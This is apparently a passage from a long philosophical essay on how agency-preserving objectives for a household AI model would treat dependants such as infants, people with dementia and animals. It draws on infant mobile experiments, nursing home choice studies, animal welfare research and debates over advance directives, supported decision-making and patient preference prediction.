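London and Heidari do allow some paternalism. The assistant could stop her at the door if it knew what she would choose on reflection, she was unaware of an important fact, it had no way to tell her, and stopping her did not impose a burden greater than the risk. If the path has iced over and she can understand a warning, the assistant should warn her. They expect justified cases to be rare, partly because a helper will often be wrong about someone's values. In one of their examples, a relative installs a monitoring device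 because he values an older person's safety, but she would rather have her privacy.

The model also distinguishes weak benefits from meaningful ones. A weak benefit only adds an option that a person mildly prefers, such as a speaker that plays music on a spoken command. A meaningful benefit improves her access to basic capabilities or her ability to live by her own goals. Unlocking a room that the adult has no plans to use would be a weak benefit at most, while relieving the infant's earache would be a meaningful one.

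That ranking is better than any count of bits produced, but the model does not require the assistant to act on it. London and Heidari leave open whose interests should come first, and their conditions apply only to interactions, meaning changes to someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. If the assistant unlocks the room and ignores the infant, it has changed nothing for him, so it has broken neither condition.

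### Where the model needs a life plan

For simplicity, London and Heidari assume that people are adults who can make their own decisions. The values in v are well informed and considered, and M has no meaning without them. When someone can no longer decide, London and Heidari would have a proxy choose what that person would have chosen, given the goals and values the person expressed. The adult could do this for her mother, but nobody could do it for the infant, who has expressed no such values, or for a woman who has had a severe cognitive disability all her life.

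For these two, only the thresholds remain. London and Heidari justify them by saying that everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan. The infant will have that interest one day. A person who never will has just as much reason to want her pain relieved, but their justification does not mention that reason. Nussbaum gives a better justification. As Stark notes, she bases human dignity on people's animal nature as well as their reason.

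The thresholds depend on the person's characteristics. According to a note in the paper, someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of a capability such as control over her environment, so her threshold is lower. This matters a great deal for the grandmother when she is dying. Suppose she rates 1 for comfort and 2 for control without the strong painkiller, and 6 for comfort and 0 for control with it. The comfort threshold is 5. If the control threshold drops to 0, she meets both thresholds with the drug. If it stays at 3, she is below at least one threshold with or without the drug. For people in that position, London and Heidari state only a minimal duty not to impede their access to basic capabilities any further, which could count against a drug that takes away what control she has left.

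Lowering the threshold gives the right answer here and avoids Kittay's objection to a norm that Sesha can never meet. But it also leads a helper that underestimates someone's abilities to conclude that it owes her less.

The formal definition of a meaningful benefit leaves a related gap. An interaction can qualify by improving either Q* or M. To improve Q*, it has to make possible something better than a way of living already in Q*. If pain has kept the grandmother below the comfort threshold, Q* is empty, so relieving her pain cannot qualify by improving Q*. It can still improve M if comfort is among her own goals. The infant has no considered goals, so if pain has emptied his Q*, relieving it does not qualify either way. London and Heidari clearly do not intend this, since they write that the most significant benefits lift people above a threshold they could not reach before. Adding a clause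 for the case in which Q* stops being empty would close this gap.

### Who does the converting

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, apply the approach to the everyday work of AI developers, using audits of medical AI as their main case. They think general principles such as autonomy and justice give developers too little to act on. They propose that developers ask which of Nussbaum's capabilities a tool affects, and then which conversion factors determine whether people benefit. For example, a bicycle expands what people can do in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but may do nothing for someone in a desert.

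An audit of this kind would find faults that a test with able users misses. A heater that responds to a spoken phrase works for the adult but not for her mother, who has forgotten the phrase. A dial might solve the problem until she can no longer use that either. The most important conversion factor for a dependant is often another person, and at that point the heater will keep her warm only if someone else turns it on.

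Ratti and Graves also point out that technology changes the institutions around it, as when telemedicine cuts costs but alters how patients and doctors deal with each other. Similarly, if the household's assistant keeps the grandmother's room at the right temperature by itself, her daughter may stop coming in each evening to check. The grandmother would then be just as warm but lose her daughter's visits.

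## Whether control matters to those who have little of it

An automatic heater keeps a grandmother warm, but it also removes a dial she might have liked to turn. If small amounts of control matter a great deal to dependent people like her, agency-preserving objectives protect something real for them, and the fault is mostly in how the objectives measure control. A better measure won't fix the objectives if such control hardly matters to her.

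The evidence bears on three separate claims. The first is that a being wants control, which shows in what it chooses or works for. The second is that it benefits from control, which shows in its mood or health. The third is that control is all that matters to it, in which case an objective that preserves only agency would leave out nothing that matters to that being. One of these claims can be true without another, since people often want things that do them no good and benefit from things they would rather avoid.

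### Babies who make a mobile move

The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to the mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to move it this way. Rovee-Collier came to think control itself had become the reward, though the babies might simply have liked watching the mobile move.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes other experiments from the 1970s that support this view. In some, babies set off a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. They kept doing this after they had stopped watching, except to glance quickly and check that it had worked. John Watson reported in 1972 that babies smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

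Watson's comparison is the most useful of these for judging an AI objective, because the effect was the same and only the babies' control over it differed. But an object that responds to a baby's movements behaves a little like a person, so some of the smiles may have been social.

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) repeated the mobile experiment with motion-capture cameras and 16 healthy babies aged three to four months. The mobile hung still at first, and then an experimenter made it turn. Next, a ribbon connected the baby's foot to the mobile for up to six minutes, so the baby could turn it by moving that foot. Finally, the researchers detached the ribbon, and the mobile hung still again.

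When the experimenter moved the mobile, the babies moved their feet 34% less than before, which counts against the idea that a moving mobile simply excites them. With the ribbon on, their foot movement rose from 6.4 metres in the first minute to 10.1 metres in their most active minute. After the ribbon came off, they kept moving their feet at 10.3 metres a minute. Sloan and colleagues think the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to recover the connection.

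The numbers are less clear than this suggests. The drop of 34% implies that the babies were already moving about 9 metres a minute before the mobile first moved, so their final rate was only a little higher than their starting rate. Every baby also went through the phases in the same order, so some of the increase could have come from restlessness or from getting over the surprise of a moving mobile. The babies differed a great deal. One boy doubled his activity within a minute, while others sped up slowly or never met the usual standard for having noticed the connection. The researchers analysed only the boy's case in full detail.

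The pauses may be better evidence than the kicks. With the ribbon on, babies typically moved for about 3.2 seconds and then lay still for about 2.3. A baby who only wanted to see the mobile turn should have kept kicking, but a baby who never stops can't find out whether he is the cause. If the mobile turned exactly when he moved, a baby who moved 58% of the time would have an effective empowerment of

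H₂(0.58) = 0.98 bits

This is close to the 1-bit maximum for two actions, whereas steady kicking would give him zero. The babies therefore behaved much as if they were trying to maximise effective empowerment. However, they also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile, so some of the pausing may have been a reaction to something new.

Researchers disagree about how much a baby has to understand to behave like this. *Making the World Behave*, a review of mobile experiments, reports computer simulations in which a simple learner also moves more by repeating whatever brings a reward, without any grasp of cause and effect. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) built a model that actively looks for causes. It reproduces the burst of kicking after the mobile stops responding, and they report that rival models fail under some conditions.

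Brain recordings from three-month-olds provide another kind of evidence. According to *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, one team found that disconnecting the mobile set off a brain response that may reflect a broken expectation. Another team found that the babies' brains responded differently to events they caused than to irregular events they did not cause, although the irregularity could explain some of the difference.

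For an assistant, whether causing things is good for the infant matters more than whether he knows he is the cause. The smiles Watson reported are the most direct evidence that it is good for him. The kicking shows that babies will work to produce the effect, but it is little evidence of whether doing so makes them better off.

### Causal learning as a form of empowerment

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who worked on the paper with Yiu, suggests that control may matter so early because children's causal learning is closely tied to empowerment. To find out what causes what, a child has to vary an action and see whether the result changes with it. Someone trying to increase the mutual information between actions and outcomes would do the same. Knowing more about causes then gives the child more control, which makes further experiments possible.

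The proposal fits the popularity of rattles. It also fits an experiment in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car against a block, which switched on a light, and copied the action to get the light. When the car moved by itself, the children learned to look towards the light but did not try to switch it on.

Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, using three imaginary machines that made stars. One machine always made stars of the same size, one made random sizes, and one let the user choose the size by picking a slot. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children chose the one that let them pick the size, and 20% chose the random one. For play, only 31% of the children chose the machine that let them pick, about what guessing would produce. Adults still preferred that machine for play, with 59% choosing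 it.

The children clearly recognised control when a task required it. The question about play is a closer test of whether they wanted control for its own sake, and their answers showed no clear preference. They were also much older than the infant and had far more control over their lives, so we can't infer much about him from the result. If Gopnik is right, though, the infant's kicks are worth protecting partly for the abilities they lead to. That reason doesn't apply to his grandmother, who is losing abilities.

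### Choice in nursing homes

The best-known evidence that control benefits old people comes from Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), which reports an experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. At separate meetings, the home's administrator stressed to residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and to residents on another that the staff were responsible for them. Residents on the first floor in the study could make more of their own choices, and each had a plant to care for. The staff looked after the other residents' plants.

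Residents with more responsibility improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives happiness figures for 45 residents a week before the meeting and three weeks after it. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other floor.

The experiment has two large weaknesses. Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors rather than individual residents, so anything else that differed between the floors could have affected the result. Mike Hall suggests in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor may have had better staff, more sunshine or fitter residents. The treatment also combined a speech, several choices and a plant, so encouragement from the person in charge may have helped even if the choices did nothing.

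Eighteen months later, Langer and Rodin reported that the benefits had lasted and that fewer residents had died in the group with more responsibility. The consultancy SUE Behavioural Design gives the death rates as 15% in that group and 30% in the other. The result became one of the most cited in the field, but a correction soon changed the published z-score from 3.14 to 1.73. If the treatment had made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance in about one in 600 such studies by the original figure, but in about one in 12 by the corrected one. Hall counts over 900 citations of the follow-up and perhaps as few as three of the correction.

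Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, and the psychologist James Coyne thinks any effect was probably spurious. The corrected figure is too weak to support the claim that choice keeps people alive, though a study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect. The results for mood and activity are somewhat better supported. Stuart McKelvie, who reread both papers, noted in a 2014 message to other psychology teachers that the people who rated residents did not know which treatment each resident had received.

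*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* reports a similar experiment with a comparison group of only 14. Residents who had more choice and responsibility gained more in self-esteem and in how competent they felt. These measures overlap with the treatment, since a resident who has just heard that she is in charge of her life may well describe herself as more capable.

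Richard Schulz's 1976 visitor study came closer to isolating control. Schulz divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups, three of which received visits from university students. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Another knew the times in advance but could not choose them. A third received visits without warning, and the fourth had none. The residents who chose did better than those with unannounced visits or no visits, but no better than those who only knew when to expect someone, so predictability alone could explain the benefit.

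Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the same residents for up to three and a half years after the study ended. Those who had benefited declined sharply, while the others stayed about the same. Ending the visits took away company and predictability as well as control, so the decline doesn't show that losing control caused it. Each group also had only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have changed the averages. Even so, the follow-up is a reason for caution about giving dependants a benefit that will soon stop.

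Later research suggests a modest link with well-being. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* pools eight studies of how far residents felt that others controlled them. The correlation was −0.16 with well-being overall and 0.02 with physical well-being. With psychological well-being it was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between residents. The pooled measures also include lack of motivation, which overlaps with low mood, and unhappy residents may be more likely to see their carers as controlling.

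A sense of control may also matter less near the end of life. In *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time*, very old people who felt more in control did not live longer. The researchers speculate that accepting limited opportunities to act may have helped them. The study was observational and looked only at survival, and feeling in control is different from having a working button, so the result is weak evidence against giving the grandmother a button.

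None of these studies shows whether choice helps someone with advanced dementia. Langer and Rodin left out residents who could not communicate, and badly confused people cannot answer most questionnaires. The end-of-life planning study found that many people with early-stage dementia give consistent answers. This suggests they can choose, but not that choosing makes them feel better.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting Watson's method. They would give some people with advanced dementia a button that plays music, and play the same music at the same times to others without one. They could then watch both groups for agitation, sleep and signs of pleasure, which they can observe without a questionnaire. If both groups did equally well, the music would matter more than control over it.

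### Choice and control in captive animals

Researchers can compare controlled and uncontrolled events more strictly in animals. Englund and Cronin review such work in *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023). They define choice as selecting from more than one alternative, and control as the ability to produce desired results predictably. Control in this sense is narrower than empowerment, which also includes the ability to produce results that nobody wants.

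Some of the strongest evidence that control benefits animals concerns unpleasant events. In one experiment, monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about the same level of cortisol, a stress hormone, as monkeys that never heard it. Monkeys with no control over the noise had higher levels. In marmosets, extra light or heat improved behaviour, and behaviour improved further when the marmosets controlled the source themselves.

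In the marmoset experiment, the animals benefited from light and heat before they had any control over them, and benefited further once they had control. An assistant that cared only about control, or only about warmth and light, would miss one of these gains.

Other experiments test what animals want. Pigeons, rats and monkeys prefer having two options to one even when the reward is the same. In another study, monkeys preferred choosing the order of a set of computer tasks to letting the computer assign it, even when the computer used the same orders they had picked before. Capuchin monkeys sometimes selected an icon they liked less, apparently to stop it from shrinking and disappearing from the screen.

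These experiments hold the reward constant, so they are better evidence of a desire for control than the baby studies are. But the monkeys' preference for choosing doesn't show that choosing made their lives better. The monkeys were also practised at computer tasks and had far more agency than a newborn baby.

Evidence from zoos is more realistic but harder to interpret. Gorillas and chimpanzees showed more signs of positive mood when they could choose between indoor and outdoor areas. A pair of polar bears paced less, made fewer other repetitive movements, and played together more when they had access to private dens. They used the dens only 2% more of the time, so Englund and Cronin suggest that the choice helped more than the dens themselves. But the dens may have mattered a great deal on the few occasions when the bears needed a refuge, and two bears are too few to show which explanation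 is right.

Englund and Cronin believe that choice improves welfare, but acknowledge that few studies link choice directly to well-being and that most of the research concerns primates. The case is therefore less certain for the household's dog than for a capuchin monkey. Englund and Cronin also say researchers still need to find out how many options are best and what happens when keepers take choices away.

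### What a measure would have to register

The evidence gives the assistant some reason to protect small forms of control, most clearly control over unpleasant events. Empowerment can measure them if its description of the world is detailed enough. If the mobile turns when the infant kicks and hangs still when he doesn't, the ribbon gives him 1 bit. In a sum of everyone's empowerment, this counts for as much as doubling his mother's options from eight to sixteen, and it requires only a ribbon. But an assistant that tracked only rooms, doors and appliances would measure no gain. The measure also has to track what the infant can sense, as the original definition of empowerment does.

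The fairer formula that Heitzig and Potham propose handles the mobile less well than empowerment does. If every situation counts as a goal, the formula scores a fixed routine as highly as free choice, so a mobile on a timer is worth the same 1 bit to the infant as one he controls. Empowerment gives the timed mobile zero, which better matches the behavior of Watson's babies, who smiled only at effects they caused.

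Neither formula distinguishes between kinds of control. A lever that stops a frightening noise and a switch that works a lamp each count as 1 bit, but the monkeys' cortisol levels are a reason to provide the lever first. The assistant would again need a judgement about welfare to rank them.

The difficulty of a choice also matters. According to *Updating the Five Provisions*, an account of welfare-focused animal care, a choice supports welfare only if the options lead to different results and suit the animal's abilities. Choices that are too complex for the animal may frustrate it. Heitzig and Potham's adjustment for mistakes partly accounts for difficulty by limiting the number of options offered to someone who often errs, but it has no term for frustration.

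A good measure would also count refusal. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* describes how some trainers teach dogs to rest their chins on a support during care and to withdraw consent by moving away. Lifting its chin gives a dog control over being brushed only if the person then stops. In that case the dog has two actions with different results, or 1 bit of control. The assistant would have to recognise both keeping still and moving away as actions, and an untrained dog may refuse in ways that are harder to read.

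How often a being uses an option is a poor guide to how much that option matters to it. Englund and Cronin cite research on American mink that spent far more time in nest boxes than in swimming baths. Yet the mink worked much harder to reach the baths, and their cortisol rose only when researchers shut them out of the baths. An assistant that judged options by time spent would remove the baths, even though they mattered more to the mink.

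Another problem is that both formulas score what someone can do now and later but ignore what she could do before. Suppose the assistant lends the grandmother a working music button for a week and then takes it away. If everything else stays the same, she has an extra bit for seven days and then returns to her old score, so the week counts as a pure gain. But Schulz's residents ended up worse off after their visits stopped. To allow for that possibility, the measure would need a penalty for taking away control that someone has come to rely on.

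## Infants, dementia and agency that lies in the future or the past

A score that counts only what people can do from now on ignores what they used to be able to do, and it depends heavily on their stage of life. An infant has little control now but will probably have a great deal as an adult, while a woman with dementia is losing the control she once had.

### How the horizon decides who gets help

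Suppose the grandmother and two infants each have an infection that will kill them today unless somebody fetches an antibiotic. One infant is otherwise healthy. The other has an incurable disease and will die at the age of two. The assistant adds up everyone's future empowerment, discounted by γ for each year of delay:

Gain from treatment = Σ γᵗ × (bits in year t)

The figures that follow are invented, and none of the published proposals contains them. The healthy infant has 0.1 bits a year until he is 18 and 3 bits a year from then until he dies at 80. The other infant has 0.1 bits a year for two years. The grandmother has 1 bit a year for three years. If one bit held for one year counts as a bit-year, treatment gains:

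| Discount factor γ | Healthy infant | Grandmother | Infant who will die at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 187.8 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.18 |

Without discounting, the healthy infant's treatment is worth more than sixty times the grandmother's, but with a discount factor γ of 0.8, hers is worth three times his. A real child gains control gradually, so it would take a steeper discount to put the grandmother first. Engineers often set γ below 1 only to keep an infinite sum finite, but here the value they choose determines who gets the antibiotic.

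A doctor with a single dose might also choose the healthy infant, because the infant has the most life to lose. The same arithmetic is harder to defend for everyday help. Suppose a lesson would add a tenth of a bit to each of the infant's 62 adult years. Without discounting, the lesson is worth 6.2 bit-years. That is twice the value of giving the grandmother a working two-button panel for the rest of her life, so the assistant would teach the lesson instead of fixing her panel.

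Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power, which reverses this result. With no discounting and ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the repair reduces the sum inside their formula by 1.5 and the lesson by only about 0.5. However, no choice of γ adds years to the life of the infant who will die at two, so a longer horizon only makes his share of the total smaller.

### The right to an open future

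Many people would agree that adults should protect the control an infant will later have over their life. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 argument that children have a right to an open future. Millum explains the argument in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults have rights to choose their religion, their work and where they go. A young child cannot exercise these rights, but other people can violate them in advance. For example, a two-month-old cannot walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate his right to do so later. Feinberg therefore says these rights are held in trust until the child grows up.

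Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of ordinary schooling after the eighth grade. Feinberg thought the children's own future choices also needed protection. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) discusses the case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* points out that theories on which rights protect choices seem to leave some people without any rights, including children and people with severe mental disabilities. Feinberg's idea of holding rights in trust partly solves this problem. It covers a child who will one day be able to choose, but not the infant who will die at two, or the grandmother.

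Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Millum argues that nobody could raise a child this way. To give a child every opportunity that free speech protects, for example, parents or the state would have to supply the means to publish a newspaper and broadcast on television.

Asking parents only to avoid closing off their children's options doesn't help much. In one of Millum's examples, a sect admits only people whom it baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's daughter for free. If Graeme refuses, she can never join. In another, Shamina takes a good job in a new city, where her son's school teaches no music and one fewer foreign language. Both parents close off options, but neither seems to wrong their child. An assistant that maximised the children's future options would favour the baptism, and would disfavour the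 move unless it opened other options for Shamina's son.

Millum also thinks the example of the missing legs is misleading. Cutting off an infant's legs injures him now, and it destroys his capacity to walk, which is much worse than closing off some particular walks. A more moderate right, to a reasonable range of valuable options, avoids these objections, but no one can say what it protects without first deciding which options are valuable. In a later article, *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum concludes that the child's interests and other familiar rights already explain everything that a right to an open future is supposed to explain.

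Designers of an option-counting assistant face the same difficulty once they go beyond abilities almost everyone needs, such as hearing and walking. The assistant would also need a view about character. Most people would criticise parents who did not try to shape their child's moral feelings, but an objective that ignores what people want gives an assistant no reason to prefer a kind child to a cruel one with the same number of options.

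### What an option-maximising tutor would get wrong

Suppose the healthy infant is now seven and the assistant is his tutor. Snow has closed the schools. He could play outside for four hours with 3 bits of control over what happens, or do homework with none. The free afternoon is worth

3 × 4/8,760 = 0.0014 bit-years

because a year has 8,760 hours. Spread over 62 adult years, that comes to about 0.00002 bits a year. If the homework would add any more than this to what he can do as an adult, a tutor that did not discount would keep him indoors. It would make the same choice the next day, and on nearly every other day of his childhood.

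*The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society* (Gheaus, 2015) uses snow days in three imagined worlds to show what is wrong with this. In the first, children play in the snow while adults struggle to work. In the second, teachers email extra homework, and the children grow up slightly more prosperous. In the third, adults take a holiday too, share the work of clearing the roads and join in the play. Gheaus expects that people from the first world would not trade their childhoods for the extra prosperity, though people from the second might not understand what they had missed.

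Gheaus opposes the view that childhood is valuable only as preparation for adult life. The philosopher Samantha Brennan tests this view by imagining a pill that instantly turns a newborn into an adult. If childhood were only preparation, taking the pill would be rational. Gheaus thinks taking it would be irrational, because it would remove a part of life that is good in itself. A good childhood includes free time, unstructured play and a sense of being carefree, and later success cannot make up for a miserable one.

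Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift go further and suggest that some goods belong specially to childhood. They say being carefree is good for a child but a flaw in most adults. Gheaus doubts this, because adults can also enjoy play and aimless exploration, and being carefree is a fault at any age only if it makes someone irresponsible. The disagreement matters little for the tutor, because both sides think the seven-year-old should have his afternoon in the snow for its own sake.

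A tutor with a good model of child development would schedule a lot of play, because play helps children develop. Gheaus accepts this, and Gopnik's account of causal learning gives a reason why. But the tutor would choose the games that taught the most and stop them when the learning slowed. It would also have no reason to let a dying child play, unless the play itself gave him control. If play is good in itself, he has as strong a claim to it as any other child.

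### Margo's pneumonia

With dementia, most of a person's agency may lie in the past, and people debate whether it still has authority. Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no apparent order. She did not seem to remember names, but she was cheerful. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* points out that this description leaves out the confusion and fear that often come earlier in the disease.

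The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she was well, had signed an advance directive, a document that sets out someone's medical wishes for a time when they can no longer decide. In it, she refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In Dworkin's example, she now has pneumonia, which is easy to cure but will kill her without treatment.

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. People have experiential interests in things they value for the pleasure of doing them. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of a casual golfer, whose life would be no worse if she had never liked golf. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as being close to one's children or finishing important work. Margo still has experiential interests, and the antibiotics would serve them. Dworkin thinks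 she can no longer form critical interests, so the ones she formed earlier still stand, including her interest in not living out her life in this condition. He concludes that her doctors should follow the directive.

Dworkin also argues from autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why anyone should respect a choice that harms the person who makes it. He prefers the answer that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Another answer, that people usually know their own interests best, doesn't explain why they have a right to act against what they believe is good for them, as many smokers do. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life by her values, so her present choices lack the authority of autonomous ones, although she keeps a right to have others act in her best interests. Her earlier choice about how her life should end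 still has that authority, and Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and is then in an accident. If the man pleads for blood while he is competent, doctors should give it to him, even if they expect him to regret it tomorrow. Now suppose he pleads for blood while deranged by the accident, and a transfusion would bring him back to his senses, appalled at what was done. Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy. The expected regret is the same in both versions, so the difference must be whether he is competent when he pleads.

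The example shows that competence matters, but it is a less convincing guide to Margo's case. The Witness will return to his old self and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo will never recover enough to be appalled that she received antibiotics. Dworkin also assumes that she is the same person who signed the directive, and admits that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not.

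Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard such directives when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser's slides for a talk, *Advance Care Planning*, give further reasons to limit directives about dementia: people who sign them face barriers to an informed choice and are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and the directives may harm people living with it.

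But a view based only on present interests can become too narrow. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a version in which it is nonsense to say that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, denies Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and doubts his premise that they have lost the ability autonomy requires. Dworkin expects people to judge their lives as a whole, but Jaworska thinks valuing something takes much less. On her view, valuing has an emotional core that often survives after someone can no longer plan. A man with dementia may badly want a new truck without realising that it would use up money he wants his grandchildren to have. He still values their security, so a helper who steers him away from the truck helps him act on what he values.

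*Project DECIDE, part II* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease lose much of their ability to understand and reason about information, but less of their ability to appreciate what a choice means for them and to express it. That fits Jaworska's view, though expressing a choice is not the same as valuing something.

### What the assistant should do when past and present wishes conflict

Suppose the grandmother signed the same directive as Margo. She enjoys the radio, and now she has pneumonia and asks for medicine. On Dworkin's view, the assistant should tell the doctor about the directive and support following it. Dworkin accepts that people may find it impossible to refuse someone who begs to live, but says that treating her would still violate her autonomy. On Dresser's view, the assistant should get her the medicine, because she enjoys her life and the treatment is easy.

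On Jaworska's view, the assistant would have to find out why the grandmother made the request. If she wants to live because she loves having her grandson near her, that is a present value, and it can override the directive. If she only wants the doctor to stop asking questions, her request has much less weight. The assistant would probably have to learn which reason is hers from many ordinary days before she fell ill.

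An assistant that maximised her empowerment would also fetch the medicine, but it would do so even if she and the directive both refused it. This is because death would end her control, and its measure of empowerment counts neither the directive nor what she asks for.

The directive also shows that the objective is inconsistent over time. When she decides whether to sign, her choice determines whether she will be treated years later, so an assistant that will obey the directive gives her 1 bit of control over that outcome. Empowerment counts only actions that start now, so once she is ill and the signature is in the past, obeying adds no empowerment and takes away whatever control she has left. The assistant would therefore have a reason to promise to obey and later a reason to break that promise. To make directives reliable, designers would have to commit the assistant in advance to obeying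 them.

 

Dresser and Jaworska have the better case when an easy treatment would let a contented woman go on living. Dworkin's argument is stronger when the treatment is burdensome, or when she no longer enjoys or values anything, because then nothing in her present life weighs against her earlier decision.

### Helping people to decide

Most conflicts in the household are smaller than Margo's, and the grandmother may need help making a decision rather than someone to make it for her. In supported decision-making, a person with impaired capacity chooses someone she trusts to help her decide but keeps the final say. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2022) describe three parts of this process in *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy*. The person and her supporter identify the areas of life in which she wants help, settle what kind of help she wants, and make an explicit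 agreement.

In their example, Jane has moderate dementia, and her doctor offers a new drug that might improve her daily functioning but could cause small bleeds in her brain. Her husband John takes notes. The couple discuss the drug over coffee and on evening walks, John calls the doctor with questions, and their daughter joins in. At the next appointment Jane looks nervously at John, who nods, and she tells the doctor that the family has decided together to decline the drug.

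Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives this approach legal support. It says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and countries must give them access to the support they need to use it. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (De Sabbata, 2020) explains that the UN committee overseeing the convention reads the article as requiring an end to guardianship. If nobody can discover what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they think is good for her. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* reports that nearly 40 US states recognise supported decision-making in legislation.

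The committee's reading has many critics, and De Sabbata collects their objections. Paul Appelbaum warns that under that reading nobody could make an old person with dementia accept help with money or health, even if she could no longer meet her own needs. Others point out that someone in a coma cannot take part in a decision. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather add that it can be hard to distinguish helping someone express a wish from changing the wish. De Sabbata accepts some of these objections but thinks the older approach has similar faults. A single test of capacity suits dementia badly, because a person may be confused one day and lucid the next, or may state her wishes once somebody moves her to a quieter room.

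*A Real Bucket of Worms*, which gathers the views of people with dementia and their families, finds that a substantial group of those with dementia would rather hand some or all decisions to people they trust. Veit, Earp and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Tradeoffs between Autonomy and Wellbeing in Supported Decision Making*, therefore suggest asking how much someone values making her own decisions, as well as how well she can make them. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and note that overriding a bad decision can make a person's life worse.

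Peterson and colleagues concede that there is too little evidence to say whether formal legal agreements benefit the people they are meant to help, and that a well-meaning supporter can become overbearing. Medical research offers some encouraging evidence. People with Alzheimer's disease usually take part in it with a friend or relative, and in one study, those who could not give valid consent joined in the decisions about research as much as those who could.

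An agency-preserving assistant could patiently support the grandmother. It could repeat an explanation as often as she liked, and with Heitzig and Potham's formula it would shorten a menu that confused her. But the measures do not distinguish support from manipulation. If Jane's answer settles whether she gets the drug, she has 1 bit of empowerment, no matter who shaped the answer. Effective empowerment falls to zero if she refuses every time, whether John steers her to refuse or she has her own reasons.

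### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When someone can no longer take part in medical decisions even with support, and has left no directive, doctors in many countries ask relatives what she would have chosen. Researchers have proposed using software to help predict that choice. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and predicting a patient's choice from characteristics such as her age, education and religion.

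Critics objected that this would treat her as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version, in which developers would train a language model further on material by or about the patient herself. Another team's prototype, which used somewhat different methods, was up to 70.6% accurate, about as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be, or more so. Earp and colleagues also hope such a tool would ease the stress on families.

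In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If the patient's messages show what she wanted, her family can read them and see whether she was joking and how long ago she wrote them. Otherwise, the model falls back on patterns from other people, though its answer still sounds personal. It might infer from her taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films that she would refuse life support. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and context.

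The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because many weak clues can together support a prediction even if none of them is conclusive. But relatives could check the search tool's results themselves, which they could not do with a prediction, and being able to check matters a great deal when the decision is whether someone lives.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not count as precedent autonomy for Dworkin, because he requires an actual past decision about the patient's present circumstances. Without one, other people are making a life for her that they think suits her character, and their guess is only evidence about her best interests. Earp and colleagues report one suggestion that would meet this requirement, which is to have the model draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent, so that she can correct and approve it.

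On Dresser's and Jaworska's views, the model learns from the wrong period of the patient's life. About 30% of patients change their treatment preferences in ways that are hard to predict, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. A model trained on the grandmother's old emails would reflect her preferences when she wrote them, and might miss how much she now enjoys the radio. Earp and colleagues agree that carers should still ask about a patient's present attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right.

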